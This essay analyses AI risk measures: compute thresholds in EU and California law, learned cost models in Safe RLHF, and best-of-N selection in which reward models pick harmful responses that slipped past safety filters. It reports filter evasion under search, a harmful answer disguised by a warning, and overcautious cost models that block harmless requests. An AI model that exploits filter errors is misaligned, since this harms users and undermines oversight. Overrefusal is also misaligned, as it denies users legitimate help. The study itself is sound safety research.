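Laws on advanced AI rely on a much more remote count, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and classes such a model as a systemic risk. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model (including by simulated attack), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

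These duties began to apply in August 2025. The month before, the Commission issued guidelines for the affected companies, partly to answer complaints about the burden, according to Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The main delay is to the rules for high-risk systems, a separate category that depends on what a system is used for (Mayer Brown, 2026).

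California's threshold is ten times higher. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the state's law, SB 53, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53 Setting New Standards for Frontier AI Safety Disclosures*. These developers have to publish a safety framework and update it every year, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers, as ZwillGen summarises. Violations can cost up to $1 million each, according to Baker Botts' *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models*.

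SB 53 targets harm from a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. Several uncertain steps lie between a count of operations and that harm: from operations to capability, from capability to misuse or accident, and from there to injury.

Both thresholds work more like a fixed fine than a strict limit. A developer may train as large a model as it likes, but crossing the line adds a fixed set of duties, so a developer planning a run slightly over the line has a reason to stay just below it.

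Training operations become a less reliable measure of capability in three ways. First, algorithms improve. If the operations needed for a given capability fell threefold a year (an illustrative rate), a model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations in 2027 would match one trained with almost 9 × 10²⁶ in 2025. Models below an unchanged threshold would then be far more capable than before.

Second, a developer can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. If the teacher model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and the student took 10²⁴, the student's count is 500 times lower, though it may have much of the teacher's skill. A recital of the EU Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data but doesn't mention the teacher's own training. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* notes that open models small enough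 for a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, which complicates regulation. Better algorithms and distillation probably both contribute to this short lag.

Third, a model can do more with more computation after training, by reasoning for longer or by running as many copies at once. None of this appears in the training count. Epoch AI publishes estimates of how fast several of these quantities grow, and it's easy to confuse them:

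| Quantity | Growth in a year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | 5× | Operations used to train leading language models, trend since 2020 |
| New chips | 2.5× | Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, trend since 2024 |
| All chips, raw computation | 2.6× | Peak 8-bit operations per second of all AI chips sold to date, to mid-2026 |
| All chips, capacity for agents | 4.6× | Estimated number of agents' requests that the same chips could serve at once |

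The first two figures come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The last two come from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and cover the same chips over the same year. Comparing them shows directly how a count can drift from what it is meant to measure. Newer chips have more memory and exchange data faster, which increases their capacity to run agents more than it increases their raw operations. A count of raw operations would have understated the growth in that capacity by a factor of almost 1.8.

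The capacity figure describes the chips' potential output rather than their actual output. According to the Russian-language report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the calculation assumes that each request adds about 1,000 tokens to a stored context of 262,000. When Epoch AI checked one type of chip with a real model, the chip handled about half the predicted load. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow because the next generation of chips offers a smaller improvement.

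### Revising a threshold

Both laws provide for updates as technology changes. The EU Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Under SB 53, a state department recommends changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

Whether to raise or lower the threshold is less obvious. The largest training run known to Epoch AI when it compiled its summary, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 50 times the EU's threshold and five times California's. With growth of 5× a year, leading developers go from the EU's threshold to California's in about 17 months. Chips also do 49% more operations per dollar each year, so the price of a run of 10²⁶ operations falls by about a third annually, and smaller companies will be able to afford one. A regulator who wants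 to cover only the leaders would therefore raise the threshold, perhaps to 5 × 10²⁶ after one year. One who wants to cover every model above a fixed level of capability would lower it to about 3 × 10²⁵ over the same year, at the illustrative rate of improvement, so the two thresholds would differ by a factor of 15.

Whether a resource threshold should stay fixed or rise over time depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger comes from being first with a new ability, before anyone has prepared defences, the leaders matter most. If it comes from the ability itself, such as helping someone make a weapon, the danger remains after many companies have models with that ability, and a rising threshold would exempt a growing number of dangerous models.

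### A cheap first filter

The best defence of compute thresholds is that they are a first filter, and that later tests are used to judge the risk. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, when there is no model to test. A regulator can check it from the number of chips, their type and the days they ran. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours, or 289 days on 10,000 chips. A project of that size is hard to hide, and an error of 10% in the estimate would rarely matter. Nearly all developers fall far below the threshold and need no further attention.

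Faster hardware makes this check harder but not impossible. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At the same rate per chip, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two days. A regulator would need regular records from the data centre, since occasional inspections could miss the whole run.

A resource threshold can misclassify models in two ways, and later tests can correct only one of them. If a harmless model is above the threshold, its developer pays for an assessment that finds little, but a dangerous model below the threshold isn't assessed at all. This is a reason to set the threshold low and to have another way of selecting models for assessment. The EU Act has a lower threshold and lets the Commission designate models below it, while a provider above it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. California's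 revenue test has the opposite effect, because it exempts small companies with highly capable models from the heaviest duties.

### A charge instead of a threshold

Neither law charges for each operation, but a government could. Suppose the legal duties cost a developer $5 million for any run above 10²⁶ operations. They then cost the same for a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations as for one of 5 × 10²⁶, so the law gives the developer no reason to make the larger run somewhat smaller. A charge of $0.5 million per 10²⁵ operations would come to $5.5 million for the smaller run and $25 million for the larger.

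The charge also falls more gradually as algorithms improve. If the operations that a model needs drop from 2 × 10²⁶ to 0.7 × 10²⁶, the charge falls from $10 million to $3.5 million, whereas the duties under the threshold rule end entirely.

However, a regulator learns nothing from a payment about whether a model is dangerous. Developers above a threshold have to run tests, report incidents and publish a plan, and this information is more useful to a regulator than the money if capability is hard to infer from compute. A charge on training alone would also push every developer towards distillation and longer reasoning after training, while a threshold mainly pushes those close to it. Charging for all computation would remove that incentive, but most of the charge would then fall on ordinary use of models that nobody considers dangerous.

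## Classifier scores and learned cost models

A resource count is precise but only loosely related to harm. A harm classifier scores the content of an output directly, but its score is an estimate and is sometimes badly wrong.

Developers use these scores to filter outputs or to train the model. A filter blocks any output whose score exceeds a threshold, and a developer can add one to a finished model. In training, the score serves as a cost, and the algorithm keeps the average cost over many outputs below a ceiling. After training, nothing checks individual outputs unless the developer also adds a filter.

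An average can hide a harmful output. If nine responses each have a cost of −4 and a tenth has a cost of 6, the average is −3, which meets a ceiling of −3. A filter that blocks any response with a cost above zero would block the tenth, but it treats costs of −4 and −0.1 as equally acceptable, which matters when a system chooses among the outputs that pass.

### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score highly on a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons of responses. A single overall comparison forces people to weigh helpfulness against harm. *Safe RLHF* gives the example of a question about how to become a serial killer, where a full answer is both more helpful and more harmful than a refusal. The researchers therefore asked annotators to judge helpfulness and safety separately. Annotators agreed with each other 69.0% of the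 time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

Besides the harm comparisons, the cost model learns from safe and unsafe labels. Annotators labelled a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech and self-harm. Training treats

1/(1 + e^(−C))

as the probability that a response with cost C is unsafe. A cost of zero means 50%, and a cost of 2 means 88%.

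The original aim was to keep the cost of every response at or below zero. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, explain that this is hard to achieve with a neural network, because it applies to every response the model could possibly give. Safe RLHF and many later methods limit the average instead:

maximise the average reward subject to average cost ≤ −d.

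The ceiling, −d, was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a small language model from 2023. After three rounds, the share of responses that annotators judged harmful had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the responses more helpful. Some of this improvement came from new data, because from the second round the researchers wrote prompts by hand to elicit harmful responses and added the successful ones. The cost model classified responses as safe or unsafe with 95.6% accuracy in the first round, but only about 85% in the second and third.

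The researchers also compared the limit with seven fixed penalty weights on the same cost model, using GPT-4 as the judge. Weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed safety. Weights of 1 and 2 avoided both extremes but improved the model less than the limit did. The limit's advantage may come from adjusting the weight during training, but an untested fixed weight might have matched it. Both methods relied on the same scores, so the comparison doesn't show which works better when the scores are wrong.

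*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends this formulation by requiring every version of the model that runs during training to meet the limits, including the altered versions that the algorithm tries out to collect feedback.

### Errors in both directions

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* tested the original cost model against one trained only on safe and unsafe labels, without comparisons. The researchers generated responses to 1,000 prompts with each method's language model and scored them all with both cost models. Human experts then judged the responses.

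| Language model | Cost model used as a filter | Responses passed | Harmful responses among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Original | 94 | 8 (8.5%) |
| Safe RLHF | Rival | 786 | 72 (9.2%) |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Original | 230 | 13 (5.7%) |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Rival | 898 | 56 (6.2%) |

The original cost model passed far fewer responses, but almost the same share of them were harmful. In the first set of 1,000, it blocked at least 628 responses that the experts considered safe. A filter can therefore block many more responses without making the ones it passes much safer.

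Many of these errors seem to come from single words. One response told a novelist that a character can't realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and should call a locksmith. The original cost model rated this response 0.80 on a scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe), and rated a refusal that called social engineering dangerous and unethical 0.70. On XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless questions with alarming words, the original model scored 0.07 and 0.32 out of 1 on two sets of responses. The rival scored 0.91 and 0.96, close to human judges.

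These results come from the developers of a competing method, and they are hard to reconcile with the original model's accuracy of about 85% in its own tests. Different prompts or a different cut-off could explain part of the difference.

Some harmful responses contain words typical of a refusal. When asked how to launder money through a business, the Safe RLHF language model produced a warning that this was highly illegal, followed by a description of moving the money through a series of accounts. On 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests, the rival cost model classified 98 of the Safe RLHF model's responses as unsafe, compared with 14 of the new language model's. But the new language model had been trained against that same cost model, so the comparison favours the new model.

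A language model trained against a score that is sensitive to particular words can learn to refuse harmless requests. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that several models released in 2023 refused innocent questions because they contained words such as "kill". Such refusals have since become less prominent, and the book warns against blaming the training method for them.

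### Choosing from the accepted set

The accepted set consists of the outputs that pass a filter, including harmful ones the filter misses. Its contamination is the share of harmful outputs in it. A system that picked from the set at random would return a harmful output with that probability. Many systems instead generate several outputs and return the one with the highest reward.

In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) analyse a system that draws N independent responses to a prompt, discards those that fail a safety filter, and returns the remaining response that scores highest on a reward model. If none passes, it returns nothing. They call it safety hacking when the system returns a harmful response that passed the filter.

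In the earlier examples, a larger search gave harmful options more chances to get under a limit. Here, the expected share of harmful responses among those that pass is the same for any N, but the size of the search affects which kind is likely to have the highest reward score. The winner of a few draws is a fairly typical accepted response, while the winner of thousands comes from the very top of the reward scores, where harmful responses may be much more common than in the accepted set as a whole.

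To put numbers on this, choose any reward level t. Let p_S be the chance that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above t. Let p_H be the same chance for a harmful draw. The probability that the system returns a harmful response is at least

(1 − p_S)^N − (1 − p_S − p_H)^N

and at most

1 − (1 − p_H)^N + (1 − p_S − p_H)^N.

The lower bound on the chance that a harmful response wins is the chance that at least one accepted harmful response scores above t and no accepted safe one does, since a harmful response must then win. The upper bound is 1 minus the chance of the opposite case, in which at least one accepted safe response scores above t and no accepted harmful one does, since a safe response must then win.

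Suppose p_S is 0.1% and p_H is 1%. With 100 draws, the system returns a harmful response between 57% and 96% of the time. If p_S is 1% and p_H is 0.1%, the range is 3.5% to 43%. Trying other values of t can narrow these ranges. Both formulas depend on how often responses of each kind score above t, not on the overall share of harmful responses in the accepted set.

In the extreme case, no accepted safe response has a reward above a certain level. If 1% of draws are accepted harmful responses above that level, the chance of returning a harmful one is at least 63% with 100 draws and at least 99% with 500. More generally, suppose the reward level rises with the number of draws, N. If the expected number of accepted safe responses above that level falls to zero as N grows, while the expected number of accepted harmful ones grows without limit, the chance of returning a harmful response approaches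 1.

This can happen even when the reward model's errors are normally distributed rather than heavy-tailed. If true rewards are bounded, the errors only need a larger standard deviation among accepted harmful responses than among accepted safe ones. Normal errors were fairly benign in the earlier results on Goodhart's law, but those results assumed that errors were unrelated to true value.

### Small average errors and long searches

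Wachi and colleagues also prove that a small average error is no protection against a long enough search. Suppose a language model can give only two responses to a prompt, a safe one with probability 1 − ε and a harmful one with probability ε. The filter passes both, and the reward model scores the harmful one slightly higher. The system then returns the harmful response whenever it appears at least once in N draws, which has a probability of

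1 − (1 − ε)^N ≥ 1 − e^(−Nε).

To make this probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

N ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ).

If the harmful response appears once in 1,000 draws, about 3,000 draws give a 95% chance of returning it. The filter is wrong on only 0.1% of draws, so the root-mean-square error of its score is at most about 0.03. The reward model's error can be arbitrarily small, as long as it puts the two responses in the wrong order.

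This example proves that the failure is possible but doesn't estimate how common it is. The harmful response wins every time because the example makes the reward model rank it first. The formula also shows that if a better filter makes the harmful response ten times rarer in the accepted set, the search has to be ten times longer to find it. That is a real gain for a system that draws 16 responses, but a much smaller one for a system that draws millions.

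### The toy problem

Wachi and colleagues simulated the effect with three kinds of response:

| Kind of response | Share of draws | Passes the filter | True reward | Standard deviation of the reward model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 39% | Yes | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Harmful, wrongly accepted | 1% | Yes | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Rejected | 60% | No | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Contamination is 2.5%. Of the responses the system returned, 2.3% were harmful at N = 1 and 99.96% at N = 8,192, and the average true reward fell from about 0.79 to 0.20. With 8,192 draws, about 80 harmful responses pass, and the largest error among them is about 2.4 standard deviations, which gives a score of about 2.6. About 3,200 safe responses also pass, but their errors are so much smaller that the best of them scores only about 1.5.

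The controls show that a large search alone doesn't raise the rate. Choosing at random from the accepted set kept the rate near 2.5% for every N. When both kinds of accepted response had the same error, 0.2, the rate fell to zero by N = 32 because the safe responses were actually better. With an error of 0.6 for harmful responses, the rate was 70% at N = 8,192. The filter made the same mistakes in all these versions, so no one could have predicted from its accuracy which one would be safe.

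### The test with language models

For a more realistic test, Wachi and colleagues took 714 prompts from three collections of harmful requests and drew 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They filtered the responses with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. A response passed if the classifier gave it at least a 95% probability of being safe, which sets a 5% limit on the estimated probability of harm. Responses counted as truly harmful if a separate classifier, from the HarmBench benchmark, labeled them harmful.

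Two reward models, Beaver and Skywork, each ranked the accepted responses. The responses, the filter's decisions and the harm labels were the same for both. The percentages below are shares of the cases in which at least one response passed the filter, and rounding affects some of the sums.

| Draws | Reward model | Harmful response returned | No safe response had passed | A harmful response outscored every safe one |
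|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Either | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0% |
| 256 | Beaver | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| 256 | Skywork | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

Drawing more responses almost always produced at least one safe response that passed the filter, so a shortage of safe candidates can't explain the rise under Beaver. That reward model ranked a harmful response first more often. Skywork ranked the same responses differently and halved the rate. A developer therefore couldn't have predicted from the filter's accuracy on these responses alone whether a larger search would make the system more or less safe.

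Beaver is the helpfulness model from the first round of Safe RLHF. In its training data, helpfulness was rated independently of harm, so a detailed answer to a harmful request could score higher than a refusal. This may be one reason why it favoured harmful responses here, though Wachi and colleagues didn't test that explanation. If it is right, separating the two judgements means that the reward model no longer provides any protection when the filter fails.

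With ShieldGemma as the filter instead, the rate under Beaver rose from 12.1% to 14.8%. At N = 256, when both safe and harmful responses passed the filter, a harmful one ranked first 35% of the time. These rates exclude prompts where no response passed, whose share fell from 14% to 1% with more draws. Across all prompts, the share that got a harmful response therefore rose somewhat more, from roughly 10% to 15%.

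The increases are much smaller than in the toy problem. The results for 256 draws, including Skywork's good one, may not hold for many thousands. The prompts were all adversarial, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. A classifier assigned the harm labels, so some of the apparent failures may be its mistakes. The theory covers only independent draws. An agent that revises its answer in response to earlier scores could exploit errors faster, but Wachi and colleagues didn't measure that.

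### Regularised sampling

One remedy is to choose less aggressively. Wachi and colleagues propose a method, constrained pessimistic sampling, that still applies the filter but then picks at random from the accepted responses, with more weight on those with higher rewards. A response with reward r gets the weight

max(0, (r − c)/β),

where β (beta) controls how even the weights are and the system sets c so that they average 1. Suppose three accepted responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, c is 0 and the weights are 0, 1 and 2, so the system picks the best response two thirds of the time and the middle one a third of the time. With β = 0.1, it always picks the best. With β = 10, the weights are 0.9, 1 and 1.1, which is almost a uniform choice.

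The method first clips all rewards to a range of width R, so that no weight can exceed 1 + R/β. This caps the effect of selection. If κ (kappa) is the contamination of the accepted set, the chance of returning a harmful response differs from κ by at most

√((R/β) × κ(1 − κ)),

whatever the number of draws. In the toy problem, κ is 0.025, R is 4 and β is 1, so the chance can't exceed 34%. The actual rate was far lower, between 1.5% and 2.4% for every N. Reducing β to 0.02 brought back much of the problem, with a rate of 15% at N = 8,192.

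With the cap in place, the filter's average error is informative again. Contamination is at most e²/(s²q), where e is the root-mean-square error of the filter's safety score, s is the score needed to pass and q is the share of responses that pass. If e is 0.1, s is 0.95 and q is 0.83, contamination is at most 1.3%. The cap turns this into a limit on the final rate, which plain selection of the best response does not have.

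Regularised sampling can be less safe than plain selection. With Skywork and 256 draws, it returned a harmful response in 8.7% of cases, compared with 6.8% for plain selection. Skywork's highest-scoring accepted response was less likely to be harmful than a typical accepted response, so choosing it reduced the risk. Regularised sampling stays closer to the typical accepted response, so it lost some of that benefit. The cap limits how far selection can raise or lower the risk. A developer who doesn't know which of these a reward model will do may still want the cap, because it limits any increase.

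Neither method can make the accepted set itself cleaner. Even with completely random selection, users would receive harmful responses at the rate κ.

### A charge on the same score

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use the cost score as a penalty instead of a filter. Their system draws several responses and returns the one with the highest value of r − λC, where r is the reward and C is the cost. No response is ruled out in advance. An invented example shows how this differs from a filter that blocks any cost above zero:

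| Response | Truly harmful | Reward | Cost | Score with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No | 1 | −5 | 6 |
| Careful answer | No | 5 | −3.5 | 8.5 |
| Disguised harmful answer | Yes | 7 | −1 | 8 |
| Openly harmful answer | Yes | 9 | 6 | 3 |

The filter blocks only the openly harmful answer, so the system returns the disguised harmful answer, which has the highest reward of the other three. With the penalty, the disguised answer's relatively high cost lowers its score, and the system returns the careful answer. But if the reward model overrates the openly harmful answer and gives it 15, its score after the penalty rises to 9 and the system returns it, while the filter still blocks it. If the cost model underestimates the disguised answer's cost as −3, both methods return that answer.

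The bounds for the filter also apply to the penalty if every response is accepted and r − λC replaces the reward. A penalty therefore doesn't make a long search safe. If harmful responses have the heavier upper tail in r − λC, the search will eventually select one. This is a particular risk when the cost has a maximum and the reward doesn't, because a large enough error in the reward can then outweigh any penalty.

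Chittepu and colleagues set λ by choosing a ceiling for the average cost. They draw 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts and find the λ at which a model that favours responses with high r − λC would just meet the ceiling. Raising λ never increases the average cost, so a simple search finds this value. To be cautious, they repeat the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the prompts and use a λ near the top of the resulting range. The table shows the results for a small Llama model that returns the best of 20 responses.

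| Ceiling on average cost | Weight λ | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No weight is enough | None |

The weight λ rises sharply near the end because the responses that still get chosen have very similar costs. Raising λ lowers the average cost at a rate proportional to the variance of those costs, so when the variance is small, λ has to rise more to achieve the same reduction.

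A penalty set this way is sensitive to errors that shift every score by the same amount, which normally affect only limits. If the cost model scores every response 0.25 too high, a ceiling of −4.25 has the same effect as a ceiling of −4.50 on correct scores, and the penalty weight rises from 1.66 to 17.37.

The evidence that the charge reduces true harm is mixed. The calibrated weight gave the best balance of helpfulness and harm of any method that left the language model unchanged when the judges were reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project, although full Safe RLHF training did better. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the choice of weight made almost no difference to either. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini merged the two into one impression of quality, because its ratings for them were strongly correlated (0.73, compared with 0.13 for the other judges). That is plausible,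 but the judges they prefer learned from the Safe RLHF project's data, as did the cost model that the system was optimising, so they may share its errors. The method's guarantee also covers only the average learned cost, and individual responses can be much worse.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* combines the two approaches in training by applying a fixed penalty only to the part of the average cost above a ceiling. The average can exceed the ceiling by at most the range of the reward divided by the penalty weight, so a range of 10 and a weight of 100 allow an excess of at most 0.1. With a large enough weight, the method responds to measurement errors as a limit does. In the base example, a weight of 8 on any reading above 4 gives x = 4 with a correct meter and x = 8 with one that reads half the harm. Human judges found this method's responses less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 677 of 1,172 prompts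 and more harmful on 455. The two methods differ in both the cost model and the form of the penalty, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

None of these studies compares a strict filter with a penalty based on the same score, using the same responses and an independent judge of harm. Wachi and colleagues varied the reward model but always used a filter. Chittepu and colleagues varied the penalty's weight but didn't test a filter. The 256 stored responses per prompt from the first study would be enough for such a test. A researcher could use Llama Guard's score as a filter and then as a penalty, match the two on average helpfulness, and count the harmful responses each returns as N grows. A third version could filter first and then apply the penalty to the responses that pass. In the invented example, this version returns the careful answer even when the reward model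 overrates the openly harmful one.

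## Designs that allow for a wrong measure

A designer who suspects that a measure is wrong can try to improve it, for instance by collecting better labels for a cost model, or keep it and change how it restrains the optimiser. Every design of the second kind gives up some benefit and relies on an assumption of its own, and none corrects every kind of error.

### Safety margins

The simplest design sets the limit below the harm the designer is willing to accept. In the base example, lowering b from 4 to 2 corrects for either of two errors: the meter misses the first two units of harm, or it reads half the true harm. In both cases the meter reads 2 at x = 4, which is 2 too low, so the optimiser stops there.

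Raising the penalty weight from 6 to 12 corrects only for the halved reading, where it makes the penalty 6 for each true unit of harm. If the meter instead misses the first two units, a weight of 6 already gives the intended x = 4. Raising the weight to 12 lowers x to 2, which only reduces the benefit.

If the measure is correct, the lower limit cuts the benefit from 32 to 18. The higher penalty cuts it to zero, since even the first unit of activity adds less than 12. This difference depends on the benefit curve. With a marginal benefit of 18 − 3x, both precautions lead to x = 2 and reduce the benefit by the same amount.

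A margin has to cover the measurement error at the option the optimiser chooses, which may be far larger than the average error. Lowering a limit by 2 keeps harm at the intended level only if the error at that option is at most 2. Suppose a meter is correct for 99 options and reads 5 too low for the hundredth. The average error is 0.05, but if the hundredth option passes the limit and has the most benefit, the optimiser picks it, so the designer needs a margin of 5.

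If the errors are random, the margin also has to grow with the number of options searched. Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed, and the designer wants at most a 1% chance that any option over the true limit passes. The margin must then be 2.3 standard deviations for one such option, 3.7 for 100 and 4.8 for 10,000. If the chance of an error larger than x instead falls as 1/x³, searching 100 times as many options requires a margin 4.6 times as wide. A margin based on errors in randomly chosen outputs will therefore be too narrow for outputs that an optimiser has selected.

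When the measure leaves out a harmful activity, a margin can increase total harm. In the earlier example with an unmeasured substitute y and k = 1, lowering the limit from 4 to 2 moves the optimiser from (4, 3) to (2, 4). If each unit of y does 3 units of harm, total harm rises from 13 to 14.

### Confidence about an average

Statistics can set the margin for sampling error. Safe RLHF limits a language model's average cost, but a developer has to estimate that average from a sample of responses. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) present HC-RLHF, a method that adds a test to account for sampling error.

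The method divides the available prompts into two sets. It trains a candidate model on the first set, generates responses to the second and scores them with the cost model. It then calculates an upper bound on the candidate's average cost:

average cost in the sample + t × s/√m.

Here m is the number of responses, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. For a large sample and a 10% tolerance for error, t is about 1.28. If the bound is at or below the ceiling, the developer receives the candidate. Otherwise the algorithm reports that it found no solution, and the developer can keep the old model.

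Suppose the ceiling is 0, the sample average is −0.1 and the standard deviation is 4. With 4,000 responses the bound is −0.02 and the candidate passes, but with 1,000 responses the bound is 0.06 and it fails. More data lets a developer use a smaller margin and give up less helpfulness.

The algorithm guarantees at most a 10% chance of returning a model whose expected cost exceeds the ceiling. Such a model can pass only if the calculated bound falls below its expected cost, which happens at most 10% of the time. The guarantee assumes that the sample average is roughly normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples. It also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test, which is false when people rephrase harmful requests to get past the model.

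Training compares many versions of the model on the same data, so the estimated harm for the chosen version tends to be too low. HC-RLHF allows for this by using a wider margin in training than in the final test. The training margin is four times the usual margin for a training batch plus twice the margin for the test set. With a standard deviation of 4, the training margin would be about 2.7 for a batch of 64 responses, compared with 0.08 for the final test on 4,000.

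The test has to use data that wasn't used to choose the candidate. A developer who keeps retraining until something passes brings back the selection problem. If ten candidates each have an expected measured harm just over the limit, and each has an independent 10% chance of passing, there is about a 65% chance that at least one passes.

In 30 trials with a small model, a training set of 1,000 and a 10% tolerance, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the ceiling. This is consistent with the guarantee, but every candidate passed the test, so the trials don't show whether it would stop a bad one. In a second experiment, Chittepu and colleagues compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five ceilings from 0 down to −12, running each method once per ceiling. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12.

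The extra caution did not appear to reduce helpfulness. On 100 unseen prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's response more helpful than Safe RLHF's 55% of the time and less helpful 30% of the time. It also rated HC-RLHF's response less harmful 46% of the time and more harmful 29%.

However, the test bounds only the average score from the cost model. The true average harm is that score plus the average gap, and more scores from the same model don't help estimate the gap. If the model scores every harm at half its true value, a million scores could give a very precise average of 4 when the true average is 8. The researchers checked the guarantee with their own cost model, so their trials could not detect such a bias.

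HC-RLHF's cost model also has an arbitrary zero point, because it is trained only on comparisons, without the safe and unsafe labels that Safe RLHF adds. The 10% guarantee therefore applies to a ceiling that isn't tied to any defined level of harm.

A developer could run the same kind of test on human judgements. If people examine 300 randomly chosen responses from the final model and find none harmful, the developer can be 95% confident that the harmful share is below 1% on prompts of that kind. Human review is far more expensive than automatic scoring, and it relies on people recognising the harm.

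### A penalty that starts at a threshold

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a fixed penalty that applies only to the part of the average cost above a ceiling. This avoids some of the problems of an adjustable weight. For example, with the meter that reads x + 5, an adjustable weight rises forever, but a fixed penalty of 8 for every unit of the reading above 4 leads to x = 2.

The method's bound on the excess over the ceiling comes from comparing the policy that training selects with the best policy that meets the ceiling. The second policy has no penalty, so the selected policy's extra reward must be at least as large as its penalty, which is the excess times the penalty weight. The extra reward can't exceed the range of possible rewards, so the excess is at most that range divided by the penalty weight.

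In the base example, a weight above 6, the limit's multiplier, prevents any excess. But if the marginal benefit rises to 20 − x, the multiplier rises to 16, and a weight of 8 allows x = 12. The designer therefore has to choose a weight above any multiplier that might arise. In practice, the researchers chose a moderate weight by trying several values. They didn't use the range of the reward, so they didn't set the weight to guarantee a particular maximum excess.

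The design is also sensitive to noise when the estimated average harm is near the ceiling, because each training update includes the measured harm only while that estimate is above the ceiling.

The researchers addressed errors in the measure separately, by training their own cost model on 2,500 labelled prompts and responses. They labelled a response unsafe if it contained anything that could assist harm, whatever the user's purpose. This rule can count legitimate help as harmful, for example when a novelist asks how a burglar would enter a house.

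### A penalty with a limit on top

Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, combined pollution charges with tradable licences. Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control under Asymmetric Information*, interpret the scheme as a price that rises in steps, where firms can trade the unused parts of each step. If the price at the top step is high enough, the scheme works as a penalty combined with a limit.

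In the base example, the pair is a penalty of 6 and a limit of 4 on the same reading. The table shows the amount of true harm for the pair and for each of the two safety margins. The intended amount is 4.

| Case | Limit of 2 | Penalty of 12 | Penalty of 6 and limit of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Meter misses the first two units | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Halved reading | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Doubled reading | 1 | 0 | 0 |
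| Marginal benefit rises to 20 − x | 2 | 8 | 4 |

Together, the penalty of 6 and the limit of 4 lead to the smaller of the harms that each would allow alone, both for each under-reading and for the raised benefit. If the penalty alone would stop the optimiser below the limit, the limit changes nothing. Otherwise, the optimiser stops at the limit, because its score is still rising there. Using both therefore compensates for a penalty that has become too weak or a limit that the meter has made too loose.

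Unlike a safety margin, combining the penalty with a limit doesn't reduce the benefit when the measure is correct. It protects less against the halved reading, though, because that error weakens both the penalty and the limit. When the meter reads too high, the optimiser follows whichever of the two is stricter, so a doubled reading eliminates all the benefit, as it would under the penalty alone.

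The pair's advantage depends on there being only one activity. Suppose the optimiser can switch to the unmeasured activity y, again with k = 1. The penalty alone leads to (0, 5) and the limit alone to (4, 3). The pair also leads to (0, 5), because the penalty already reduces x to zero and the limit has no effect. The pair always produces the lower measured harm, but if each unit of y does 3 units of harm, the true total here is 15, compared with 13 under the limit alone and 10 with no restraint.

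Economists have studied a related problem with pairs of pollutants. *Price versus Quantity versus Hybrid Regulation in the Presence of Co pollutants* derives rules for choosing between a tax, tradable permits and a combination of the two to regulate one pollutant. The choice depends on how the government regulates the second pollutant and whether cutting one makes it easier or harder to cut the other. These rules require knowing about both pollutants, so a designer of an AI system can't apply similar rules to an activity that nobody has noticed.

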